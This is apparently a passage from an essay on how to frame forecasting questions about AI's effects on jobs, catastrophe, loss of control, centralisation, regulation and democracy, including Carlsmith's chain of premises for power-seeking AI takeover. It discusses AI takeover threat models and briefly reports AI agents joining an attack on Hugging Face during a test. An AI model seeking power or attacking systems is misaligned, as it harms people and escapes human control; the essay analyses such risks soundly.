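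Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, either over time or compared with older graduates and young people without degrees. Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) gives the recent graduates' unemployment rate as 7.3%, compared with 6.3% in summer 2022 and 7.8% in summer 2024. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate almost two points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either.

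This conflicts less with the payroll results than it seems to. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop assistant, employment in an exposed occupation is lower than it would have been, but she isn't unemployed. Across all occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only 1.9%, which would be hard to see in a survey, and a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that there was no effect. Fairlie and Wu think that 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be detectable, and that later graduates could fare worse.

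Canadian evidence is harder to reconcile with a large AI effect. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that between 2022 and 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs most open to replacement by AI. If AI were the main cause, we would expect the larger fall in the second group. Canada also had trade disputes and rapid changes in immigration during these years, so it may not be a good guide to the United States.

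Taken together, the studies make it likely that entry-level hiring has fallen in American office jobs exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible contributor. They don't justify a confident estimate of how much of the decline AI caused, or a claim that AI has reduced employment across the economy.

Separate hypotheses about layoffs, hiring, pay, hours and new jobs would fit this evidence much better than a choice between "complements" and "displaces". Stanford's Digital Economy Lab now updates the payroll results every month, so forecasters could use its dashboard to settle, for example, whether the gap for young workers will exceed 25% by June 2028. They would still have to specify how to measure the gap. For data up to July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues first emphasised a 13% decline, adjusted for changes at individual firms, but their current, simpler measure puts the gap for the same month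 at 15%. A question with a 14% threshold would have had a different answer under each method.

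## How well do two bins fit questions about safety, centralisation and governance?

Forecasters can consult payroll records and benchmark scores, even if they disagree about how to interpret them. Questions about AI safety often lack such a measure, because people don't agree on what the bad outcome is. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of "ending badly" could mean that it kills everyone, that it kills a tenth of humanity, that people lose control of it, or that the future becomes permanently worse.

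### Four definitions of a bad outcome

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered two of these outcomes. Extinction again meant a population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for AI.

| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
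| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups thought catastrophe more likely than extinction, but the ratio depended on the date. Superforecasters thought catastrophe was 100 times as likely as extinction by 2030, but less than six times as likely by 2100. Mixing up the definitions would also hide the disagreement between the groups, because the experts' figure for extinction by 2100 (3%) is close to the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe by then (2.13%). The experts' figure for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'.

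The five-year limit excludes slower disasters. The essay *the extinction tournament* notes that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over a few decades, so it is unclear whether either would count. Suppose wars and famines caused by AI killed 2% of the remaining population every year. About 9.6% would die in each five-year period, so the answer would stay no, even though 45% would be dead after 30 years.

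A single forecaster can give very different probabilities for different bad outcomes. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who also proposed the test for gradual takeoff, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future by then. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduces the full breakdown, which shows how these outcomes overlap.

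| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die as a result within the ten years | 11% |
| AI takes over, but most humans don't die as a result within the ten years | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity damages its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The first two rows add up to the 22% for takeover, the first and third to the 20% for mass death, and the first four to the 46% for a damaged future. A journalist could truthfully report Christiano's "probability of doom" as either 20% or 46%, and readers who saw both figures might think he had changed his mind.

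Even this careful breakdown changes a definition partway through. Christiano gives 9% as the chance that most humans die for reasons other than a takeover, then uses the same 9% as an "additional extinction probability". Most humans could die without humanity going extinct. If 60% died, more than three billion people would still be alive.

The remaining 54% includes bad futures as well as good ones, because a bad future can be reversible. yefreitor, a commenter on Young's post, describes a world in which one immortal dictator holds all political power. Life under him could be terrible for a thousand years, but he might eventually mellow or lose interest, so the damage wouldn't be irreversible.

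#### Losing control

People define loss of control in many ways, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the discussion as "diverse and divided". It cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people: by exercising power over them, by making them less able to get what they want, and by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. One can happen without another. If rich and contented citizens let AI systems write all their laws, AI plays the key role in deciding their future without making them less able to get what they want.

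*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human agency on a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where their influence is strong. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By this definition, a parliament that lets an AI system set interest rates but can overrule it next week has only delegated a decision. The scale doesn't specify how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could describe a world where everyone has half their former influence, or one where half the people have kept all of theirs and the rest have none.

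Looser definitions make a yes almost certain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, includes the risk "loss of human agency and autonomy". Its description ranges from people feeling disempowered to people losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, and some people surely feel disempowered by AI already. The agent incidents of 2026 would also settle a question as loose as "Will significant risks materialise?", since METR found that in July about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined a real attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

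#### A permanently worse future

The broadest definition is the hardest to settle. Rosenberg and colleagues, who studied the disagreement between AI sceptics and concerned experts, tried to make it measurable by defining an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, annual world output stays below $1 trillion or the population stays below one million. World output was about $100 trillion in 2022, so it would have to fall by about 99% to meet the first threshold. A prosperous world under a permanent AI dictatorship would not count, and nobody could confirm that a collapse qualified until a million years had passed.

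*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why better wording can't remove the wait for an answer. Suppose we define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large part of the value of humanity's future. If a dictatorship used AI to take over the world, people living under it couldn't know whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe, because the dictatorship might still fall. Strangely, the definition would also count helping someone across the road as an existential catastrophe if it changed who was born later and one of those people founded a permanent tyranny.

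Greaves also considers definitions based on expected value, which depends on what an event makes likely rather than on what eventually happens. If well-informed people give the new dictatorship an 80% chance of lasting forever and destroying nearly all of the future's value, the expected loss is about 80% of that value, and a panel could declare a catastrophe in the first week. The event would still count as a catastrophe if the regime collapsed a year later. A forecaster using this definition gets an answer within her lifetime, but she is predicting what a panel will believe about the far future, and the panel could be wrong.

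### Harm without a date

People usually picture an AI catastrophe as sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and argues that people have neglected an accumulative one. In her account, AI causes many smaller harms, such as manipulating voters, exposing computer systems to attack and putting people out of work. Society can survive each of these, but together they weaken it until some further event causes a collapse it can't recover from.

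This could happen without any year standing out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious shock, such as a war or a banking crisis, has a 10% chance of happening each year, and that a healthy society has a 1% chance of collapsing when one does. The yearly chance of collapse is then 0.1%. If decades of smaller harms raised the 1% to 50%, the yearly chance of collapse would be 5%, even though shocks had become no more common.

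The collapse Kasirzadeh describes would have a date, so a yes-or-no hypothesis could record it. Its cause would be harder to establish. If a war destroys a society that AI had weakened, people can reasonably blame either the war or AI. McCaslin and colleagues' extinction question requires AI to be a "proximate cause", which might exclude such a case. Forecasters could instead ask when society will become dangerously fragile, but Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much fragility is too much. She suggests that setting such thresholds would require historical precedents, expert opinion and regular monitoring.

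In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, a process that may not need a final shock. Governments have reasons to look after their citizens, partly because they depend on them for taxes. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would depend on them less. Citizens might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that gain from replacing workers would have growing wealth to spend on influencing policy and public opinion. AI-written news and entertainment could shift culture in the same direction. Most people could lose power without anyone seizing it, and each step might be legal and even popular.

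A threshold fits this process poorly. Suppose we could measure people's influence over their society, and it fell by 4% of its remaining value every year. In the seventeenth year, it would fall from about 52% of its original level to just under 50%. A hypothesis with a threshold of 50% would then resolve yes, though people's lives would hardly differ from the year before.

Writers also disagree about whether gradual loss of control ends in an event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as having no single agent or defining event, yet its definition ends with "a critical event" that triggers a catastrophe. In the paper's pathway, AI takes jobs until people can't afford basic necessities. A question about gradual loss of control therefore has to specify whether it is enough for people to lose influence or whether a catastrophe must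 follow.

#### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the gradual accounts implausible because almost nobody in them fights back. Kasirzadeh describes feedback that makes each problem worse, as do Kulveit and colleagues, but neither account describes feedback that would slow it down. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, form movements and counter-movements, and push governments in different directions. The trend could then stop, reverse or turn into open conflict. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people expecting extremely powerful AI, possibly before anyone has built it.

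If Jedlička is right, a question with one date could leave out most of what happens. "Will people have lost most of their influence to AI by 2070?" would resolve no if they lost it in 2050 and won it back in 2065, and also if nothing much had happened. To separate these futures, a forecaster could ask whether the loss will occur at any point before 2070 and, if so, whether it will last for at least 20 years.

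His criticism shows that the gradual accounts leave out something important, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. People have often resisted new technology through strikes, votes and boycotts, which work because employers need workers, politicians need voters and companies need customers. A strike has little force against an employer that no longer needs workers. The main question is therefore whether strong opposition will form while people still have this leverage, and forecasters can ask it directly.

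### Asking about the steps along the way

Even if gradual disempowerment has no decisive date, forecasters can predict observable changes that would come before it. Someone who doubts that "loss of control" has a clear meaning can still estimate how likely a particular government is to let AI make decisions without human approval by 2030. The question about AI freezing assets and preventing people from voting is another example.

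The difficulty is choosing steps that show a loss of power rather than just greater use of AI. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, gathers measures of AI's role in the economy, culture and government. But as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, many such measures don't distinguish between uses that empower people and uses that disempower them. A programmer who has AI write all her code might have lost control of her work, or she might be building things she couldn't have built alone. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people involved.

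*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to measuring disempowerment itself. This large study of real conversations with AI assistants found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions involving the user's values, and users who appeared to follow them word for word. Some users treated the assistant as an authority. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people also became more common over time. A forecaster could use a measure like this to test the hypothesis that the rate of such conversations will double by 2028.

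A yes would still need careful interpretation. The researchers don't know what caused the rise, and the conversations on which users leave feedback may not be typical. The study is also about individuals, so it can't show whether citizens as a whole have less influence over their government. Someone who relies on a chatbot for every personal decision could still vote, strike and protest.

For the larger question, it helps to pair a measure of dependence with a test of whether people can still change course. One hypothesis might be that by 2040 taxes on wages, including social security contributions, will provide less than 35% of tax revenue in the median OECD country, compared with about half across the OECD today. A second might be that between 2035 and 2040 at least three national parliaments will force an agency to stop using an AI system it wants to keep.

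Neither answer alone would settle whether disempowerment is happening. Governments might shift taxes from wages to consumption for reasons unrelated to AI, and parliaments might leave AI systems in place because the public likes them. But if governments came to depend less on workers and attempts to remove AI systems repeatedly failed, the two together would be much stronger evidence of disempowerment than either on its own.

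Tracking these measures over time is sometimes more useful than checking whether they cross a threshold. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect subtle losses of control over military AI until they had ceded authority to it. It suggests that methods similar to time series forecasting, which look for patterns in repeated measurements, might give earlier warning. If officers overruled an AI system's targets in 20% of cases one year, then 16%, 12% and 8% in the following years, the decline would be visible long before the figure crossed a threshold of 5%. The decline alone wouldn't show whether the officers had become careless or the system had become more accurate, so someone would have to check a sample of the targets.

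### What counts as centralised?

"Will AI become centralised?" combines several questions: how many firms develop the best models, which countries they are in, who owns the computing power, and who can use the models. Suppose five equal firms in one country build all the leading models and let anyone download them. Development would then be completely concentrated by country but less concentrated by firm, and much of the world could use the models.

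Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market with many small firms. Five firms with 20% of the market each give an index of 5 × 0.20² = 0.20. One firm with 60% and four with 10% each give 0.60² + 4 × 0.10² = 0.40, which is as concentrated as a market with 1/0.40 = 2.5 equal firms. If these were markets for frontier AI (the most advanced AI), the hypothesis "No more than five firms control frontier AI" would be true of both.

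Counting firms can even rank markets in the wrong order. If one firm has 95% of the market and five others have 1% each, there are six firms, so a simple count makes the hypothesis false. But the index is 0.90, far above the 0.20 for five equal firms. A rule about what "control" means could exclude the five small firms, but it would need its own threshold. Since 2023, US merger guidelines have treated markets with an index above 0.18 as highly concentrated, which would include a market of five equal firms.

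The result also depends on what the shares measure. A company might have 60% of chatbot users, 30% of the revenue from businesses and 15% of the computing power. The index also doesn't account for partial ownership. A merger between two of the five equal firms would raise it from 0.20 to 0.28, but if one of them bought 40% of another, the shares and the index would stay the same, although the two firms might compete much less.

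#### Computing power and access

Computing power is very concentrated by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its data and China about 15%. These two countries alone bring the index to 0.75² + 0.15² = 0.585. The share owned by companies rather than governments or universities rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so these shares are approximate.

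Even a question about whether computing power is becoming centralised must specify whether it means concentration by country or by firm. If one American company owned new large data centres in France, India and Japan, computing power would become less concentrated by country but more concentrated by firm.

Access to AI can spread while development stays concentrated. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers it learned in training. In autumn 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models of any kind. With a lag that short, a university in Kenya can soon use something close to what a few companies have just developed. The hypothesis "Frontier AI will be centralised" would then be true of development but mostly false of access.

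A short lag doesn't make access equal. The largest open-weight models need hardware that few individuals can afford, and developers can stop publishing their models at any time. A three-month lead could also matter a great deal if the leading company used its model to find security flaws or speed up its own research. Someone worried about a company gaining military power should therefore focus on the lead, but if the worry is that poor countries will miss out, they should ask about price and hardware as well as the lag.

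Separate hypotheses would let forecasters express these differences. They could give one probability that the HHI for spending on AI computing power will exceed 0.25 at the end of 2028, and another that the best open-weight model will be less than six months behind the frontier at that time. Both could easily happen together.

### When has a government regulated AI?

Governments regulate in stages. They propose a law, enact it, bring it into force, start applying its duties and enforce them. Years can pass between the first stage and the last, so the answer to "Will the EU regulate advanced AI by the end of 2026?" depends on which stage counts as regulation. The table applies the question to the EU AI Act.

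| Meaning of "regulate" | When | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes a law | April 2021 | Yes |
| The European Parliament and member states adopt it | Spring 2024 | Yes |
| The law enters into force | August 2024 | Yes |
| Its first bans apply | February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models apply | August 2025 | Yes |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | Yes |
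| The Commission fines the developer of such a model | No fixed date | Unlikely, since the power is so new |
| Duties for high-risk uses apply | December 2027 and August 2028 | No |

The last two rows show how someone could follow European law closely and still answer no. The general-purpose rules fit "advanced AI" better, because they cover the models behind products such as ChatGPT, with stricter duties for the most powerful. The high-risk rules cover particular uses, such as hiring, whether or not the AI is advanced. A forecaster who thinks "regulate" means controlling how AI affects people's lives might reasonably care more about the high-risk rules.

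The high-risk row also shows that forecasters can't just copy a date from a law. Under the original Act, most high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that postponed them entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. A forecaster who, at the start of the year, gave the duties a 95% chance of applying by December because of the August date would have overlooked the chance that politicians would change it.

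The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies may comply to avoid a fine, in which case the law works even if the Commission never uses this power, but they may also ignore a regulator that seems unwilling to act. Counting fines doesn't distinguish these cases, so a question about fines should be paired with one about compliance, such as whether an independent audit finds that most large developers meet a specified duty. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which is another reason not to treat the end of 2026 as a final test.

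A forecaster can give a separate probability for each stage of the process. Suppose she gives a proposed law a 60% chance of being enacted by 2030 and a 25% chance of leading to at least one penalty by then. That implies a 35% chance that the law is enacted but leads to no penalties by 2030. An answer to the single question "Will there be regulation?" would not show that possibility, which might matter most to a company deciding how much to spend on compliance.

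#### Between law and no law

Some agreements never go through these stages. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

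The accord counts as a yes to "Will the US regulate advanced AI by the end of 2026?" if the question only requires leading companies to accept rules at the government's request, but not if it requires a binding federal law. The difference between binding law and voluntary commitments isn't always clear. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers by breaking public promises, so a voluntary commitment might have some legal effect, although nobody has tested this with the accord. An accord with strict auditors could also change companies' behaviour more than a weak law would.

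"The US" is ambiguous too, because states make their own laws. California's law on large AI developers took effect in January 2026 and applies to several of the world's leading companies. It counts if the question is whether these companies face any legal duties, but not if the question is whether Congress can agree on AI policy.

A better question would have several ordered answers: no commitments, voluntary commitments, voluntary commitments with outside checks, binding duties, and binding duties that a regulator has enforced. Forecasters would still need judgement to place the accord, because its value depends on how independent the auditors turn out to be. But they wouldn't have to call it either regulation or nothing.

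### Democratic or authoritarian?

Questions about who will govern AI often offer a choice between democracy and authoritarian rule. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg measures degrees and categories of democracy, so its data show what a two-way choice leaves out.

V-Dem asks experts on each country about details such as whether elections are fair and whether courts can restrain the government. It combines the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. The electoral democracy index focuses on elections and the freedoms they need. The liberal democracy index adds limits on the government and protection for individuals. V-Dem also sorts countries into four categories. Closed autocracies don't hold multiparty elections for the country's leader or legislature. Electoral autocracies hold them, but not freely or fairly enough to count as democracies. Electoral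 democracies meet that standard, and liberal democracies also have strong legal limits on the government.

One requirement for being an electoral democracy is a score above 0.5 on the electoral democracy index. Suppose two countries meet all the other requirements throughout a decade:

| Country | Score at the start | Score at the end | Change of category |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 0.80 | 0.55 | None |
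| Second country | 0.51 | 0.49 | From electoral democracy to electoral autocracy |

The first country has lost 0.25 points and the second 0.02, but only the second would resolve "Will it become authoritarian?" as yes. The change in the second country could also be measurement error. V-Dem publishes uncertainty ranges for its scores and marks countries that could belong in the neighbouring category. A question that relies on the categories should therefore state how it resolves if a country's range includes the threshold.

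Real countries show the same problem. V-Dem's liberal democracy score for the United States fell from about 0.85 in 2015 to about 0.73 in 2020, but the country stayed in the top category. India's score fell from 0.57 in 2013 to 0.34 in 2020, and V-Dem reclassified it as an electoral autocracy. A forecaster who followed only the categories would have seen the change in India but missed the substantial decline in the United States.

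Whether the world is mostly authoritarian depends on whether we count countries or people. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, but about 72% of the world's people lived in the autocracies. India has almost 18% of the world's population, so if it were classified as a democracy again, that change alone would reduce the share to about 54%. The hypothesis that "most people will live under authoritarian governments" could therefore depend on India's classification and a few smaller changes elsewhere.

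None of these measures covers AI policy. An elected government might secretly use AI to watch its citizens, and an authoritarian one might pass strict rules against dangerous products. If a few companies set the rules for the most powerful systems, AI governance might be neither democratic nor authoritarian in the usual sense. Concentrated control of AI could also help a government become authoritarian, so a forecaster shouldn't treat answers about centralisation and democracy as independent.

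Forecasters who care about political freedom could ask how far V-Dem's scores will fall in the countries with the leading AI companies, and give a range rather than choosing a category. Those who care about how governments control AI need more specific questions. For example, they could ask whether an elected legislature in a given country will have approved the rules for police use of facial recognition by 2030. They could also ask whether anyone the system misidentifies will be able to challenge the result in an independent court.

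## What happens when hypotheses are multiplied along a chain?

Some outcomes require several things to happen. For AI to take power from people, for example, someone has to build a capable enough system, put it to use and then fail to stop it. Forecasters often estimate each step separately and multiply the results, using the chain rule of probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

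Each further step multiplies the chain's overall probability by the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. This rule always holds because it follows from the definition of conditional probability, but small differences in these probabilities compound quickly.

| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
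| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

If one person gave a step an 80% chance and another gave it 90%, they might not think they disagreed much. But if they differed by that amount on each of six steps, one would think the outcome about twice as likely as the other did.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain in AI forecasting comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, against people's intentions and with catastrophic results for the long-term future. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what they could do with more power. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically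 aware".

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
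| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the first premise is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which the report doesn't defend in detail. He gives the second premise 80% because planning and awareness of power seem useful for many jobs, although collections of specialised systems might do those jobs instead. He is least sure how to think about the third. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but a company only needs a system that behaves well in the situations that system will actually meet, and testing should expose many of the failures.

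Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to give people warning before a trillion-dollar one. He still gives the fourth premise 65%, because some developers will be less careful than others and he is pessimistic about international cooperation. He gives the fifth only 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the loss of all human power. He says he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

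Each number has to be conditional on the earlier premises. The 65% for premise 4 applies to a world where people have strong reasons to build APS systems and safe ones are much harder to make. Carlsmith would give trillion-dollar damage a much lower probability if he didn't know whether anyone could build such systems. If we assume that no premise can be true unless the earlier ones are, the last column of the table gives the unconditional probabilities. Multiplying those together would give about 0.003%, nearly 2,000 times too low, because it would count the doubt about premise 1 six times.

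In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. Modest increases in the first five, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would give 10.4%. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about.

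He has several doubts about the format. He thinks people may not fully imagine a world where the earlier premises are true, and may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the overall probability. The premises are also worded too imprecisely for a prediction market to settle. He also distrusts detailed pictures of the future, including his own, and notes that most people he discusses AI risk with are worried about it.

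Carlsmith wrote a three-premise version to see whether the number of premises mattered. He assigns 65% to APS systems, 35% to the difficulty of making them safe, and 20% to a resulting catastrophe, for a total of 4.6%. He treats this as agreeing with the original, since both round to 5%. But the short version drops the requirements for strong incentives and trillion-dollar damage. It covers every catastrophe in the long version and perhaps some others, so its total should be at least the original's 5.1%. The difference is too small to matter for policy, but it shows that even a careful forecaster can give slightly inconsistent answers when he regroups the steps.

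### Where superforecasters parted from him

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the argument. Some of them had expertise in AI and some did not. They first worked alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge each other and where other superforecasters joined in. The final figures are medians from May 2023, which Carlsmith published in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

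| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Overall** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters' overall estimate was lower than Carlsmith's only because of the last three premises. For the first three, multiplying their medians gives 42%, twice his 21%. Given the first three premises, the last three have a combined probability of 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, a fiftyfold difference.

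Premise 5 accounts for the largest part of that difference. The superforecasters thought people would very probably regain control even after a trillion-dollar disaster. Premise 6 matters less, and Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics, on which forecasting skill may not help. Even with his 95% for premise 6, the superforecasters' medians would have multiplied to only 0.5%.

Their medians for the separate parts multiply to 0.2%, while their overall median was 1%. The two figures can differ without anyone having made a mistake, because the median for each part can come from a different person, as with the three invented panellists' dates for AGI.

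Carlsmith changed his mind only a little, because the written arguments hadn't moved him much, superforecasters have less of a track record on long-term questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He became somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning, since he admits higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in it.

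Their other answers also make the 1% harder to interpret. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together, these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200. The later date explains some of the increase, and the different wording may explain some too. AGI and APS systems are also defined differently, but Carlsmith doubts that this justifies giving AGI a 40% chance and APS systems an 80% chance by the same year.

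### A ten-step chain for 2043

A longer chain can produce an even lower probability. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less by 2043. The standard is demanding, since it excludes expensive superhuman systems and cheap systems with uneven abilities.

Five of the steps are things people have to achieve: the right algorithms, a way for AI to learn quickly, running costs below $25 an hour, cheap and capable robots, and a huge expansion of chip and power production. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of all five at about 1%. The other five steps require that progress is not derailed by regulation, delays caused by AI itself, war, pandemics or economic depression. They put the chance that at least one of these would derail it at 62%. Multiplying 1%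 by the remaining 38% gives the 0.4%.

The probabilities of the individual steps range from 16% to 95%. Their geometric mean, the appropriate average for numbers that are multiplied together, is about 58%. For the total to reach 10%, that mean would have to be 79%, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think would require unreasonably high probabilities for several steps.

One reader objected that some of the steps make others more likely. If running costs fall below $25 an hour, for example, companies will have a strong reason to build more chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but replied that their 46% for chips and power is already conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and would be much lower otherwise. That answers the charge that they multiplied unconditional probabilities, but it doesn't show that 46% is high enough for a world where AI can already do most jobs cheaply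 and investors can see the profits.

Other readers questioned whether all the steps were necessary. One commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* called the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive". AI systems might learn much more slowly than people and still transform the economy, because thousands of copies can learn in parallel and share the results. Christiano thought the more important omission was AI's effect on research. If AI automates research and development, it could help produce the algorithms, chips and robots that the other steps require, and AGI would arrive much sooner.

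The most technical objection is about the order of the steps. If the five achievements have only a 1% chance of happening before 2043, then if they do happen, it will probably be near the end of the period, leaving little time for a war or pandemic to derail anything afterwards. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the derailments come before AGI and prevent it, rather than undoing it later.

Whether this reply works depends on what the first five probabilities assume. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of a war that would make AGI by 2043 impossible, and a 10% chance of AGI by then if there is no war. The chance of AGI by 2043 is then 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. But if a forecaster's probability for the achievements already allows for war, it is already 7%, and multiplying it by 0.7 again wrongly gives 4.9%. The critic thought the original argument mixed the two approaches,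 because some of its reasons for expecting a derailment, such as AI helping someone create a pandemic, seemed to assume that AGI already existed.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the general objection the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people who want an outcome to look unlikely can make its probability as low as they like by listing enough steps. He says they fail to condition each step properly on the earlier ones, avoid assigning extreme probabilities, and overlook other routes to the same outcome.

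Yudkowsky's example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance would have been about 2%. He won, though a single surprise doesn't prove that a 2% forecast was wrong. Yudkowsky, as quoted in Kaufman (2016), *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, suspected that Silver had judged the later stages by imagining the candidate he knew in 2015, rather than one who had already won several contests. If Trump had survived four stages, he was probably more popular than Silver thought, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than it looked at the beginning.

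Multiplying the steps' individual probabilities can give a very wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of four steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step is therefore 50% likely at the outset, and multiplying the four probabilities gives 6%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or 33%. If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step then has an 82% chance, and the last two have about a 90% chance each if the steps before them happen.

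People also hesitate to write 98% or 99% because it feels arrogant. If six steps each have a 98% chance, the outcome has an 89% chance, but a forecaster who writes 90% for each step will get 53%. The same caution can also make a chain's answer too high. If a step has a 0.5% chance and the forecaster writes 5%, the total will be ten times too large. The philosopher David Thorstad, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and premise 5 a probability of 0.5%, and ended up with an overall risk of 0.00002%, which would have been higher if he had chosen less extreme numbers for those two premises.

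Omitted routes always make the total too low when it is meant to cover the whole outcome. Carlsmith says his 5% is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because his chain leaves out some routes. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or release one that didn't look attractive to use. A system less capable than his definition requires might also seek power.

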